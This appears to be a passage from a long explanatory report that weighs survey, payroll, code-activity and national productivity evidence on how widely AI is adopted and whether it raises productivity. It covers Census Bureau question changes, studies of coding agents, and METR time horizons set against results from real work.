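People were still citing the 95% figure despite the criticism, so 80,000 Hours released Wiblin's episode in April 2026, eight months after the first articles. In September, Zava (2026) predicted in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up* that it would keep turning up in budget meetings for years. Zava had tried and failed to reconstruct the figure, and found that the report's original web address now led to a page with a request form.

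Zava also contrasted the report with a Wharton-affiliated survey from October 2025 in which about three in four business leaders reported positive returns from AI. The two results can both be true, because a leader can believe that AI is paying off without being able to show an effect on profit. Zava attributed the entire gap to definitions, but the two research groups also chose their respondents very differently, which probably explains some of it.

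Later surveys support a milder version of the report's message. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* says that most organizations had yet to see significant results from their spending on AI. In a Deloitte survey described by Fortune (2026), only 25% of organizations had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production, although 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. The remaining 75% isn't a failure rate either, because it would include an organization that had moved 30% of its experiments into production.

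## Surveys of how many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is a much better source for the share of firms that use AI than the NANDA team's interviews. The survey gets responses from about 20,000 businesses every two weeks, drawn to represent nearly all American firms with employees, while the NANDA team interviewed people from 52 organizations that had agreed to talk. The survey also produced the third disappointing finding of summer 2025, when the share of large firms using AI seemed to fall.

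### How the Census Bureau counts AI users

The Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and splits it into six panels, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It contacts one panel of roughly 200,000 every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire once every 12 weeks. Answering is voluntary, and only about one in ten businesses responds. The Bureau gives extra weight to answers from the kinds of business that respond less, based on state, industry and size. It can't correct for differences it doesn't know about. For example, firms that use AI might be more willing to fill in online forms.

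From September 2023, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. Its examples of AI were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms said yes at first and about 10% did by late 2025.

### The dip among large firms

Slok's chart of September 2025 showed a decline among firms with at least 250 employees, from roughly 13.5% in June to about 12% at the end of August, by the reading in Tom's Hardware's *AI adoption rate is declining among large companies*. Arpit Gupta, a finance professor at New York University, shared the chart online. Asked for the main takeaway, he answered that "trillions in AI cap ex should probably be reconsidered", according to ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*. (Cap ex is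 capital spending, here mostly on data centers.)

Fortune (2025) called the dip a reversal after a steep climb in large firms' adoption, from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.2% in the second quarter of 2025. Those figures almost certainly cover firms of all sizes, because the trend line for the largest firms in the Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) starts at 5.2% in September 2023 and reaches 7.8% by August 2024.

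Tom's Hardware thought the data should be fairly reliable because the survey included 1.2 million firms. But the figure for large firms rests on far fewer. Allen reports that only 2.2% of responses in late 2025 came from firms with 250 or more employees, or about 440 per survey. If the summer's surveys were similar, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) for one survey was about

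√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 440) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

Apollo plotted the average of the latest six surveys, which reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points (1.5 ÷ √6). The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.9 points (0.6 × √2). The 1.5-point dip is 1.7 times that standard error, and chance alone would produce a change at least as large about one time in ten.

This is only a rough test. The June and August averages probably had a survey or two in common, which makes chance a slightly less likely explanation. But Slok chose the size group whose AI use had fallen the most, out of seven, and measured the fall from its peak, which makes chance more likely. The results also vary more than the formula implies. Among firms of all sizes, AI use went from 8.8% to 9.7% in two weeks, ITPro reported. With 20,000 responses, a change that large should happen by chance about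 once in 500 times, yet it's hard to believe that the number of American firms using AI rose by a tenth in two weeks.

Averaging six surveys made sense because it covers each of the six panels once, but it also keeps one odd result in the average for 12 weeks. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, put large firms' AI use in mid-August at 9%, apparently from a single survey. One result three points below the others would lower the average by half a point, a third of the whole dip.

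The Bureau also replaced its entire sample on 14 July, in the middle of the decline. By the end of August, roughly half of the surveys in the average came from the new sample. If the new firms used AI a little less than the old ones, the average would have dropped even if no firm had stopped using AI.

In 2024, the Bureau's statisticians compared firms of different sizes by fitting straight lines to 26 surveys, which reduced the effect of this kind of variation. Large firms' AI use had been growing by 0.11 points per survey. At that pace, it would grow by only about half a point in two months. This is less than the chance error in a comparison of two averages, so two months of data were too few to distinguish growth from decline.

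### Was demand really flagging?

The decline persisted at first. The Bureau published its last results for the old question on 20 November, after a government shutdown delayed them. The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* used them to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. Adoption had "fallen sharply" at the largest businesses. Apollo had meanwhile published a second note, *AI Adoption Rates Starting to Flatten Out*, which extended the claim to firms of all sizes.

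The Census Bureau asks about firms, so The Economist's 11% is closer to the share of Americans whose employer uses AI in producing goods or services than to the share who use it themselves. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey by the economist Alexander Bick and colleagues, 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their job.

The Pixel Envy blog post *A Questionable A.I. Plateau* objected that the 11% was the magazine's own calculation and that only one of its three other sources showed a decline. In that one, a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues, use of generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. A nine-point drop in three months looks more like a difference in who answered than millions of people giving up a tool. Bick's survey instead showed its fastest growth in work use so far in the quarter to November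 2025, according to Allen, when The Economist thought demand looked "surprisingly flimsy".

Bick's survey also showed a dip. Work use was 33% in August 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Allen reports that the rate rose 9.7 points over the year to November 2025, when it reached 41%, so it must have been about 31% in November 2024. Someone who looked only at those first few months could have concluded that American workers were using AI less.

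Growth in AI use among firms may well have slowed in mid-2025. Allen, who averages four surveys at a time, also finds a second-quarter slowdown in most large industries. But the evidence that large firms were cutting back was weak.

### A new question

The Census data can't show whether the dip continued through the autumn. The shutdown left a six-week gap, and when the survey resumed on 17 November, the Bureau asked about AI in "any of its business functions" instead of "producing goods or services". The measured rate for all firms jumped from about 10% to 17%. Firms that used AI only for office work could now answer yes even if their use of AI hadn't changed.

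The old figures can't be corrected by multiplying them by a single factor, because the jump varied so much between industries. Allen calculates that the rate rose by 47% in professional services, such as law and accounting, and by 159% in manufacturing. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). Reading those two figures as a trend would suggest a boom, but that conclusion would be no better justified than the summer's supposed retreat.

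The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), which Bick co-wrote, used European data to estimate how much the old wording had missed. Among firms in the European Union that use AI, about 21% use it in production processes and 35% in marketing and sales. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. In early 2025, about 7% of American firms reported using AI in production. If the same ratio held in the United States, 34% would have been using it for some purpose.

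The new question gave 17%, half the prediction. By the autumn the old rate had reached 10%, for which the same method predicts 45%, so the prediction was even further off. Bick and colleagues still conclude that the gap between workers' and firms' adoption rates was "mostly illusory", which seems too strong. They suspect that the European survey picks up more AI because it lists eight specific technologies, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. This is plausible, and it would mean that the new Census figures are also too low by European standards.

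### Firms' use of AI since the change

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. Use rose among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. The rate for all firms then grew faster, from 19.5% at the start of May to 24.6% at the start of October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the Census results. By then, Willison's average of six surveys for the largest firms had reached 40.7%.

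Firms predicted this growth fairly well. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed. In 2023, they had expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%.

The series has another break in October 2026, when the Bureau followed an executive order and replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence or SI", adding in brackets that this was formerly called AI. The adoption rate hardly moved, at 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0% in the second. But IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported in December that 13.9% of businesses now said they didn't know whether they used it. Nobody has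 established that the new name was the cause. That share had already risen from 6.5% in summer 2025 to 10% or 11% at the end of that year, after the first change of wording.

In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney and colleagues (2026) analyzed a longer set of questions that the Bureau asked in the winter of 2025–26. They found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Adoption was already at 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

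### From 9% to 88%

Depending on the survey, AI adoption in the second half of 2025 was anywhere from about 9% to 88%:

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | How the answers were weighted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, August 2025 | About 20,000 firms | AI in producing goods or services, in the last two weeks | Each firm counts equally | 9–10% |
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | About 20,000 firms | AI in any business function, in the last two weeks | Each firm counts equally | 18% |
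| Census Bureau's longer survey, winter 2025–26 | Firms from all six panels | AI in any business function | By number of employees | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 5,000–6,000 adults | Generative AI "for your job" | Each worker counts equally | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | 1,032 executives | Any of seven technologies, including robotics | By number of employees | 78% |
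| McKinsey, summer 2025 | Nearly 2,000 people in 105 countries | Regular AI use in at least one business function | By their country's share of world output | 88% |

Weighting firms by employment can, in principle, change the adoption rate a lot. If there are 99 firms with 10 employees each and one with 1,000, and nine of the small firms and the large one use AI, then 10% of firms use it. But those ten firms employ 1,090 of the 1,990 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 55%. The share of workers who use AI themselves could still be only 5% if few of the employees at those firms do.

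Allen thought that firm size probably explained a considerable share of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18% and the Atlanta Fed's 78%. Bonney and colleagues' results suggest a smaller share. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the rate from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. The Atlanta Fed also published its figure without employment weights, which was still 69%.

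The other 46 points must come mostly from differences in the questions and in who answered them. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of technologies that included robotics, self-driving vehicles and machine learning for data processing, so a factory with robots and no chatbot could count as an AI user. The rate for text generation with language models alone was 54%. Executives may also know more about their firm's AI use than whoever fills in the Census form. But the Census rate would have been only about 29% even if every business that answered "do not know" was using AI. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may feel some pressure to say they use AI because it makes their firm look efficient.

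McKinsey's 88% is the least useful figure for describing the typical business. More than a third of its survey respondents worked for organizations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, whereas about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. The survey also counted an organization as using AI if just one department used it regularly. The figure may be roughly right for the large organizations that answer McKinsey's surveys.

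More than half of businesses that use Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and bill payment, were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That is about twice the Census rate. Ramp's customers may be keener than most businesses on new software, but the measure leaves out free tools and AI built into other products, which would make it too low.

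In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but average use was 1.5 hours a week.

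### Do executives see a return?

Survey results on the returns from AI vary about as much as those on adoption. In the Wharton survey that Zava cited, 74% of the firms that measured their returns reported positive ones. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 39% of respondents said AI had any effect on their organization's profit, and most of those put the effect at less than 5% of profit. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years.

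One company could give all of these answers truthfully. Suppose it has costs of $100 million a year and a profit of $10 million, and spends $100,000 on AI tools that save it $150,000. Its return on the tools is 50%. The net gain of $50,000 is 0.5% of profit, so the company would report an effect of less than 5%. That gain is also only 0.05% of costs, so an executive asked about firm-wide productivity would reasonably say there had been no effect.

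The Wharton figure also leaves out firms that don't measure returns. If three-quarters of firms measured them, 74% of those would be about 56% of all firms. Firms that measure returns may also have bigger or more promising projects, since few would calculate the return on a pilot they had already dropped.

In a 2025 survey by the research firm S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. Some of this may reflect real disappointment, but a company that tries ten inexpensive experiments and keeps the best three has also abandoned most of its initiatives, and may be happy with the result. Deloitte's 2026 finding about how many experiments reach production and the NANDA team's 95% figure have a similar problem, because neither measures how much the surviving projects are worth.

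Executives can reliably report what their company has bought, canceled or budgeted for, but they are much less reliable on how AI has affected productivity. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged that effect on their own tasks, and an executive has to judge it for hundreds or thousands of people. A respondent's position in the firm also seems to affect the answer. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

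Executives would probably have noticed a very large effect, though. Nine in ten reported no effect, which they would not have done if AI had raised output per worker by half at most firms. Their answers are therefore decent evidence that the average gain by late 2025 was small, but not a reliable way to tell whether it was zero, 1% or 2%. The same executives predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the following three years.

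Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more widely were doing better commercially, and Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at more productive firms. AI may have helped these firms, but successful firms also have more money and skilled staff to devote to AI, so these comparisons don't establish how the firms would have done without it.

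## Records of output, jobs and pay

Records that follow people over time can show whether AI users were ahead of other workers before they started using it. In Danish payroll records for occupations such as law, marketing and software development, workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to, but the gap was already that large before ChatGPT existed.

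### Pay and hours in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to the monthly pay and hours that the Danish tax authorities record for every job. The researchers chose 11 occupations where they expected to see effects first, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and journalists. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, and about 25,000 answered each time. The second survey covered 7,000 workplaces. Because the registers also cover people who didn't answer, the researchers could check that respondents resembled everyone else in age, pay and wealth.

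They then compared how pay and hours had changed for chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2024. The differences were close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2%. An earlier version of the study, from 2025, had ruled out effects above 1% (FlowingData, 2025). Workers who used a chatbot every day, or who said it saved them over an hour a day, did no better than the rest.

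This is weaker evidence against chatbots than it sounds. In the first version, workers reported saving 3% of their time on average, and only 3% to 7% of their productivity gains reached their pay, according to Fortune (2025). Multiplying the two gives an expected pay rise of 0.1% to 0.2%, far too small for the study to detect. Hours were also unlikely to fall, since 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. If someone got 3% more done for the same pay and hours, data on pay and hours would not show the gain.

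The study therefore can't show whether chatbots made people more productive. It is much better evidence that chatbots had not transformed pay or working hours by the end of 2024, before coding agents became common.

Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at whether employers were replacing people. Employment of workers early in their careers had fallen in the exposed occupations, as other researchers had found in the United States, but it had not fallen faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This comparison would miss a firm that stopped hiring because it expected to use AI later. The researchers doubt that such effects were large, because the 11 occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings stayed at about 20%.

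The content of jobs did change. About 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted AI had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, compared with about 8% of those whose employers did nothing to promote it. AI also created extra work for people who had gained nothing from it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use.

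Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The pay of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other Danish workers, but people often change occupation because the new job pays better, so AI doesn't account for all of the difference.

### 300 million work events

Chen and Stratton had a record of what people produced, which the Danish study lacked. Their data cover about 700,000 workers, run to March 2026, and come from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps managers track engineering teams.

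Their difference-in-differences comparison has four steps:

1. Find the date when each firm adopted AI. In an earlier analysis of coding assistants, Chen and Stratton used the date when a firm began using a business license for GitHub Copilot or Cursor.
2. Measure how much the firm's output changed after that date.
3. Subtract the change over the same months at firms that had not adopted the tool.
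4. Repeat this for firms with other adoption dates and average the results.

Suppose engineers at a firm that adopts an agent in March go from 10 pull requests a month to 13, while engineers at firms without one go from 10 to 11. The estimated effect is two pull requests a month, or 20%. The subtraction removes changes common to all the firms, such as a busy season. Using many adoption dates also makes it less likely that another event explains the result, because it would have to coincide with adoption repeatedly.

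Chen and Stratton think the timing of adoption had little to do with firms' growth, because it depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small pilots took.

| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise, possibly chance | Small rise, possibly chance; more than +12% ruled out |
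| Total employment | No significant change | About zero; a fall of more than 2.9% ruled out |
| Engineers employed | No significant change | About zero; a fall of more than 13.8% ruled out |

All three coding gains from agents were statistically significant, but the only significant gain from assistants was in commits. These figures are averages for whole firms, including engineers who never used the tools. If half the engineers used an agent and submitted 46% more pull requests, the firm's average would rise by 23%. Including non-users can't explain why finished work rose less than coding, because both figures are averages over the same firms.

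Counting finished tasks would understate any productivity gain if the tasks had become bigger. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. Their data also can't exclude a worthwhile gain for a firm, such as finishing 8% more projects with the same staff.

The employment figures are reassuring about layoffs up to early 2026, but they are much less precise for engineers than for firms as a whole. They would still be consistent with a firm having cut one engineer in ten because of AI. Bessen (2026) reports in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that US software developer jobs had reached record levels after three years of AI use. That count can't show how many jobs there would have been without AI.

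### Where the extra code got stuck

Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, pull requests took longer to review, reviewers wrote more comments on them, and a larger share of the code needed revision. Reviewers also had more code to check.

Suppose a team has 50 hours a week for reviewing and spends 30 minutes on each pull request, so it can review 100 a week. With agents, the team writes 123, and each takes 35 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 72 hours. If the team sticks to 50 hours, it can review only 86, fewer than before it had agents. More likely, the engineers will keep up with reviews by using much of the time that agents save them on writing code.

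Even when reviews take no longer than before, faster coding can speed up a project only so much. If coding takes up a share *s* of the project's time and becomes *k* times as fast, then

new time ÷ old time = (1 − s) + s ÷ k

If coding is 30% of a project and becomes twice as fast, the project takes 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 of its original time, a saving of 15%. Even if coding became instant, the project would still take 70% as long. If coding is twice as fast but review, originally 20% of the project, takes 50% longer, the extra review time adds 10 points and reduces the saving from 15% to 5%.

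The 30% figure is realistic. According to Dubach, the consulting firm Bain estimated that writing and testing code takes 25% to 35% of a software project. Dubach put the improvement from doubling coding speed at 15% to 25%, which is slightly too high. By the formula, a project would take 12.5% to 17.5% less time, which makes it 14% to 21% faster.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found that gains shrank between writing code and releasing it, this time among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today use it privately. Developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of agent (those that work alongside the programmer and those that work alone) made 180% more commits but published only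 30% more releases. Taken separately, agents that work alongside the programmer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of two years of logs from 800 developers, found that those who used AI wrote much more code but also deleted much more. Part of the extra code may therefore replace other code.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak link" model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one ingredient can make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

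output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If code and human work both start at 1, so does output. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and an unlimited supply of code raises it only to 1.26. Most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling, and further gains have to come from speeding up the human work or handing it to AI.

Some of the gap may close by itself. Code can take months to reach a release, and Quartz (2026) notes that agents that can work alone became widely available only in mid-2025. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that those agents also can't publish a release themselves. But releasing more software doesn't guarantee that anyone wants it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four online marketplaces, yet total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the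 marketplaces.

### A company that tried to double its output

Companies can also try to increase capacity at the step that limits output. In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that they roughly reached the target in the tenth month.

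The announcement changed little. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain rose to about 50% as they used it more. The rest of the doubling is harder to attribute to AI.

Pull request counts can mislead when managers make them a target, but He and colleagues found that the extra pull requests were larger and more often contained features or bug fixes. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

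The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company handled the increase partly by having software do more of the reviewing. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review, and people increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed and the number of fixes after approval both stayed flat. Quality had therefore not visibly declined by April 2026, though some faults take longer to appear.

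Most of the gain came in code repositories created since 2022, with hardly any in older ones, which fits the slowdown METR measured on mature projects. The company paid for as much AI as its engineers wanted, and He and colleagues think its gains are closer to an upper limit than an average. They counted pull requests, so the study doesn't show whether customers received twice as much software.

### Why the gains might come late

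Economists have an older explanation for why a widely used technology may show few results: companies often have to reorganize before they benefit from it. Economists call steam power, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), such technologies spread widely, lead to further inventions and keep improving. AI appears to do all three. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Computers brought benefits only alongside new skills and new ways of working, according to He and colleagues.

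Productivity may even fall at first. If a company of 100 people assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, and the other 95 produce as much as before, output per person drops by 5%. National statistics count the five people's hours but not the know-how they build. If the redesign later makes everyone 10% more productive, output per person ends up well above where it started. Economists call this dip and recovery a productivity J-curve.

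Humlum and Vestergaard found signs of this kind of investment in Denmark, where about 26% of the new AI-related tasks involved fitting chatbots into the workplace. The economist Alex Imas expects productivity gains soon, arguing in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that training, reorganization and better tools will ease the bottlenecks.

A technology that never raises productivity looks the same as one at the bottom of a J-curve, because in both cases companies spend money and output doesn't rise. Messer (2026) wrote in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the productivity data won't show the AI boom until companies stop cutting costs and start building. Even if the boom never appears in the data, one can defend this claim by saying that companies still haven't started building.

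The J-curve is more useful if it predicts who should benefit first, presumably the people and firms that started earliest and invested most. The Danish data don't support this so far. Early adopters and workers at the best-equipped workplaces had seen no pay gains by late 2024, though pay is a poor measure of output. The results from He and colleagues fit better, because the developers' gains grew with use. Chen and Stratton's explanation is easier to test than a general appeal to patience, because if review is holding firms back, those that speed it up should start finishing more projects.

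### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

The official measure of productivity is output per hour worked in businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of US GDP. It rose 2.1% in 2025, according to the August 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly growth varied widely, with annual rates of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, 1.6% in the fourth, 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4% in the second.

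Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate of productivity growth for that quarter, an annual rate of 3.6%. In December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the estimate to 4.9%, which means productivity rose about 1.2% during the quarter. It was up 2.4% from a year earlier.

Productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Part of the improvement came from a correction in March 2026, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Its output figures didn't change, so measured productivity rose.

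Companies increasingly credit AI when they talk to investors about productivity, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but economists disagree about whether AI explains any of the growth in national productivity. Feng (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") that Jason Furman of Harvard, a former White House adviser, thought AI had probably contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Furman put productivity growth over that period at 2.1% a year, which would amount to about 14% by mid-2026, so AI would account for roughly one twenty-eighth of that rise. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Feng that there had been no AI miracle.

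Mihov's argument rests on total factor productivity, the part of growth left after subtracting the effects of more equipment and labor. If a company buys every worker a second machine, output per hour may rise even though technology and organization haven't improved. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used the same measure in an analysis summarized by Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026). Output per hour grew 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but total factor productivity grew only 0.07% after adjusting for how intensively firms were using their staff and equipment.

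Luck attributes the productivity growth since 2022 to the pandemic. Firms had kept more workers than they needed, and as they returned to normal staffing, output per hour rose. Across industries, this labor hoarding predicted productivity growth, while none of six measures of AI adoption did. Whether AI is raising productivity matters for public finances because the Congressional Budget Office has built AI gains into its forecasts. By Luck's estimate, each tenth of a percentage point in annual productivity growth changes US deficits over ten years by about $300 billion.

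Federal Reserve research also attributes much of the improvement to factors other than AI, namely more investment and heavier use of equipment and labor, according to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). This seems to conflict with Luck's finding that growth in capital had slowed, though the two may cover different periods. Carollo and colleagues also think that AI's effect has been small so far and that the pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

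That seems the best reading, but a modest gain could easily go unnoticed in national figures. If workers in the 11 Danish occupations really did save 3% of their time and turned all of it into output, national productivity would rise by 0.6%, since those occupations account for about a fifth of the country's hours. Over two years, that is 0.3 points a year. In the United States, the Bureau revised its growth rate for a single quarter by more than four times that much in about a month.

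## Why benchmark scores and results at work diverged

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, usually scored automatically, that researchers use to compare AI models. Models were improving quickly on them in 2025, while much of the evidence from workplaces showed small gains or none. In March, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a METR trial published in July, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

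### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues called their measure a time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. METR's calculation has four steps:

1. Pay people with relevant skills to do each task, and average the times of those who succeed.
2. Have an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and score its attempts automatically.
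3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The first version had 170 tasks. The easiest took people a few seconds, such as picking which of four files contains passwords when one is called passwords.txt. The hardest were machine-learning problems that took experts at least eight hours.

The curve in the third step has the form

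chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^β)

where t is the human time, H is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is 1 ÷ 2.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in METR's trial, had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were about five times shorter than those for 50%, which for this model means about 12 minutes and makes β about 0.86. The curve then gives roughly these chances:

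| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

An agent with a one-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks that would take a person an hour, so the horizon doesn't mean that the agent can be trusted with such work. The hour refers to the person's time, and the agent may finish or fail in a few minutes.

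### What a one-hour horizon implied for the trial

The programmers in METR's trial expected their tasks to take 112 minutes on average without AI. On the curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 37% chance of completing a task of that length. That would be a poor success rate for a tool meant to save time, and the estimate is probably too high because the two studies timed different kinds of people.

The people METR timed for the benchmark were skilled but new to each task. Becker compares them to engineers in their first days at a job, whereas the trial's programmers had worked on their projects for years. METR also had outsiders and the engineers who maintained its code fix some of the same problems in that code, and the maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast. If the same ratio held for the trial, a 112-minute task would have taken an outsider 9 to 34 hours. On the curve, the agent's chance of completing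 a task that long is between about 5% and 13%.

The calculation is rough, since the ratio comes from a single codebase and may be quite different elsewhere. The programmers could also guide the AI and use it for only part of a task, so an agent that would fail alone might still have helped them. But the calculation explains most of the apparent conflict between the benchmark and the results at work. A model with a one-hour horizon was unlikely to finish much of these programmers' work by itself, and the benchmark result didn't imply that it would.

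### Code that passes tests and code that people will accept

Automatic scoring also widens the gap. A scoring program can run the code and check its output, but it can't easily assess whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions or will cause trouble for the next person who changes it. The programmers in the trial had to satisfy reviewers who cared about all three.

A follow-up tested this difference on SWE-bench, a popular benchmark made from real problems in open-source projects. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. So if an agent passed the tests on 60% of tasks, maintainers would accept its work on only about 30%. The rejected code could still be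 useful, since a programmer might fix a naming problem in two minutes, but someone would have to find it first.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged other ways their tasks were tidier than real work. The agents didn't have to coordinate with anyone, one mistake rarely ruined a task, and nothing changed unless the agent changed it. The researchers used 16 such "messiness" factors to score the tasks that took people at least a minute. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

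Becker offers two more explanations, both about how people use the tools. METR puts a lot of effort and computing into getting the best performance out of a model, and Cursor may not have got as much out of the same models in early 2025. Work also consists of connected tasks. Suppose an AI can quickly do task A but can't do task B, which requires knowing how A was done. A programmer who gives A to the AI must study the result before starting B, and may be better off doing both tasks alone.

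### The cost of checking

As with Cursor's suggestions in the trial, whether AI saves time depends on the cost of prompting and checking as well as on how often it succeeds. If the programmer does the task by hand whenever the AI fails,

average time with AI = c + (1 − p) × T

where c is the time spent on prompting and review, p is the AI's chance of success and T is how long the task takes by hand.

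An AI might succeed 40% of the time on a task that takes a worker 60 minutes by hand. If prompting and review take 10 minutes and the worker redoes the failures by hand, the average is 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 46 minutes, which is 23% less than working by hand. If prompting and review take 30 minutes, the average is 66 minutes, or 10% more. The model's benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

The AI saves time only if prompting and review (c) take less than p × T, which here is 24 minutes. This is one reason familiarity with the code mattered so much in the trial. If an expert could do the same task by hand in 20 minutes, the AI would save time only if prompting and review took less than eight minutes.

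The formula leaves out any useful work that a failed attempt may contain, which would reduce the time lost to the failure. It also leaves out mistakes that the programmer misses, which could take hours to fix later.

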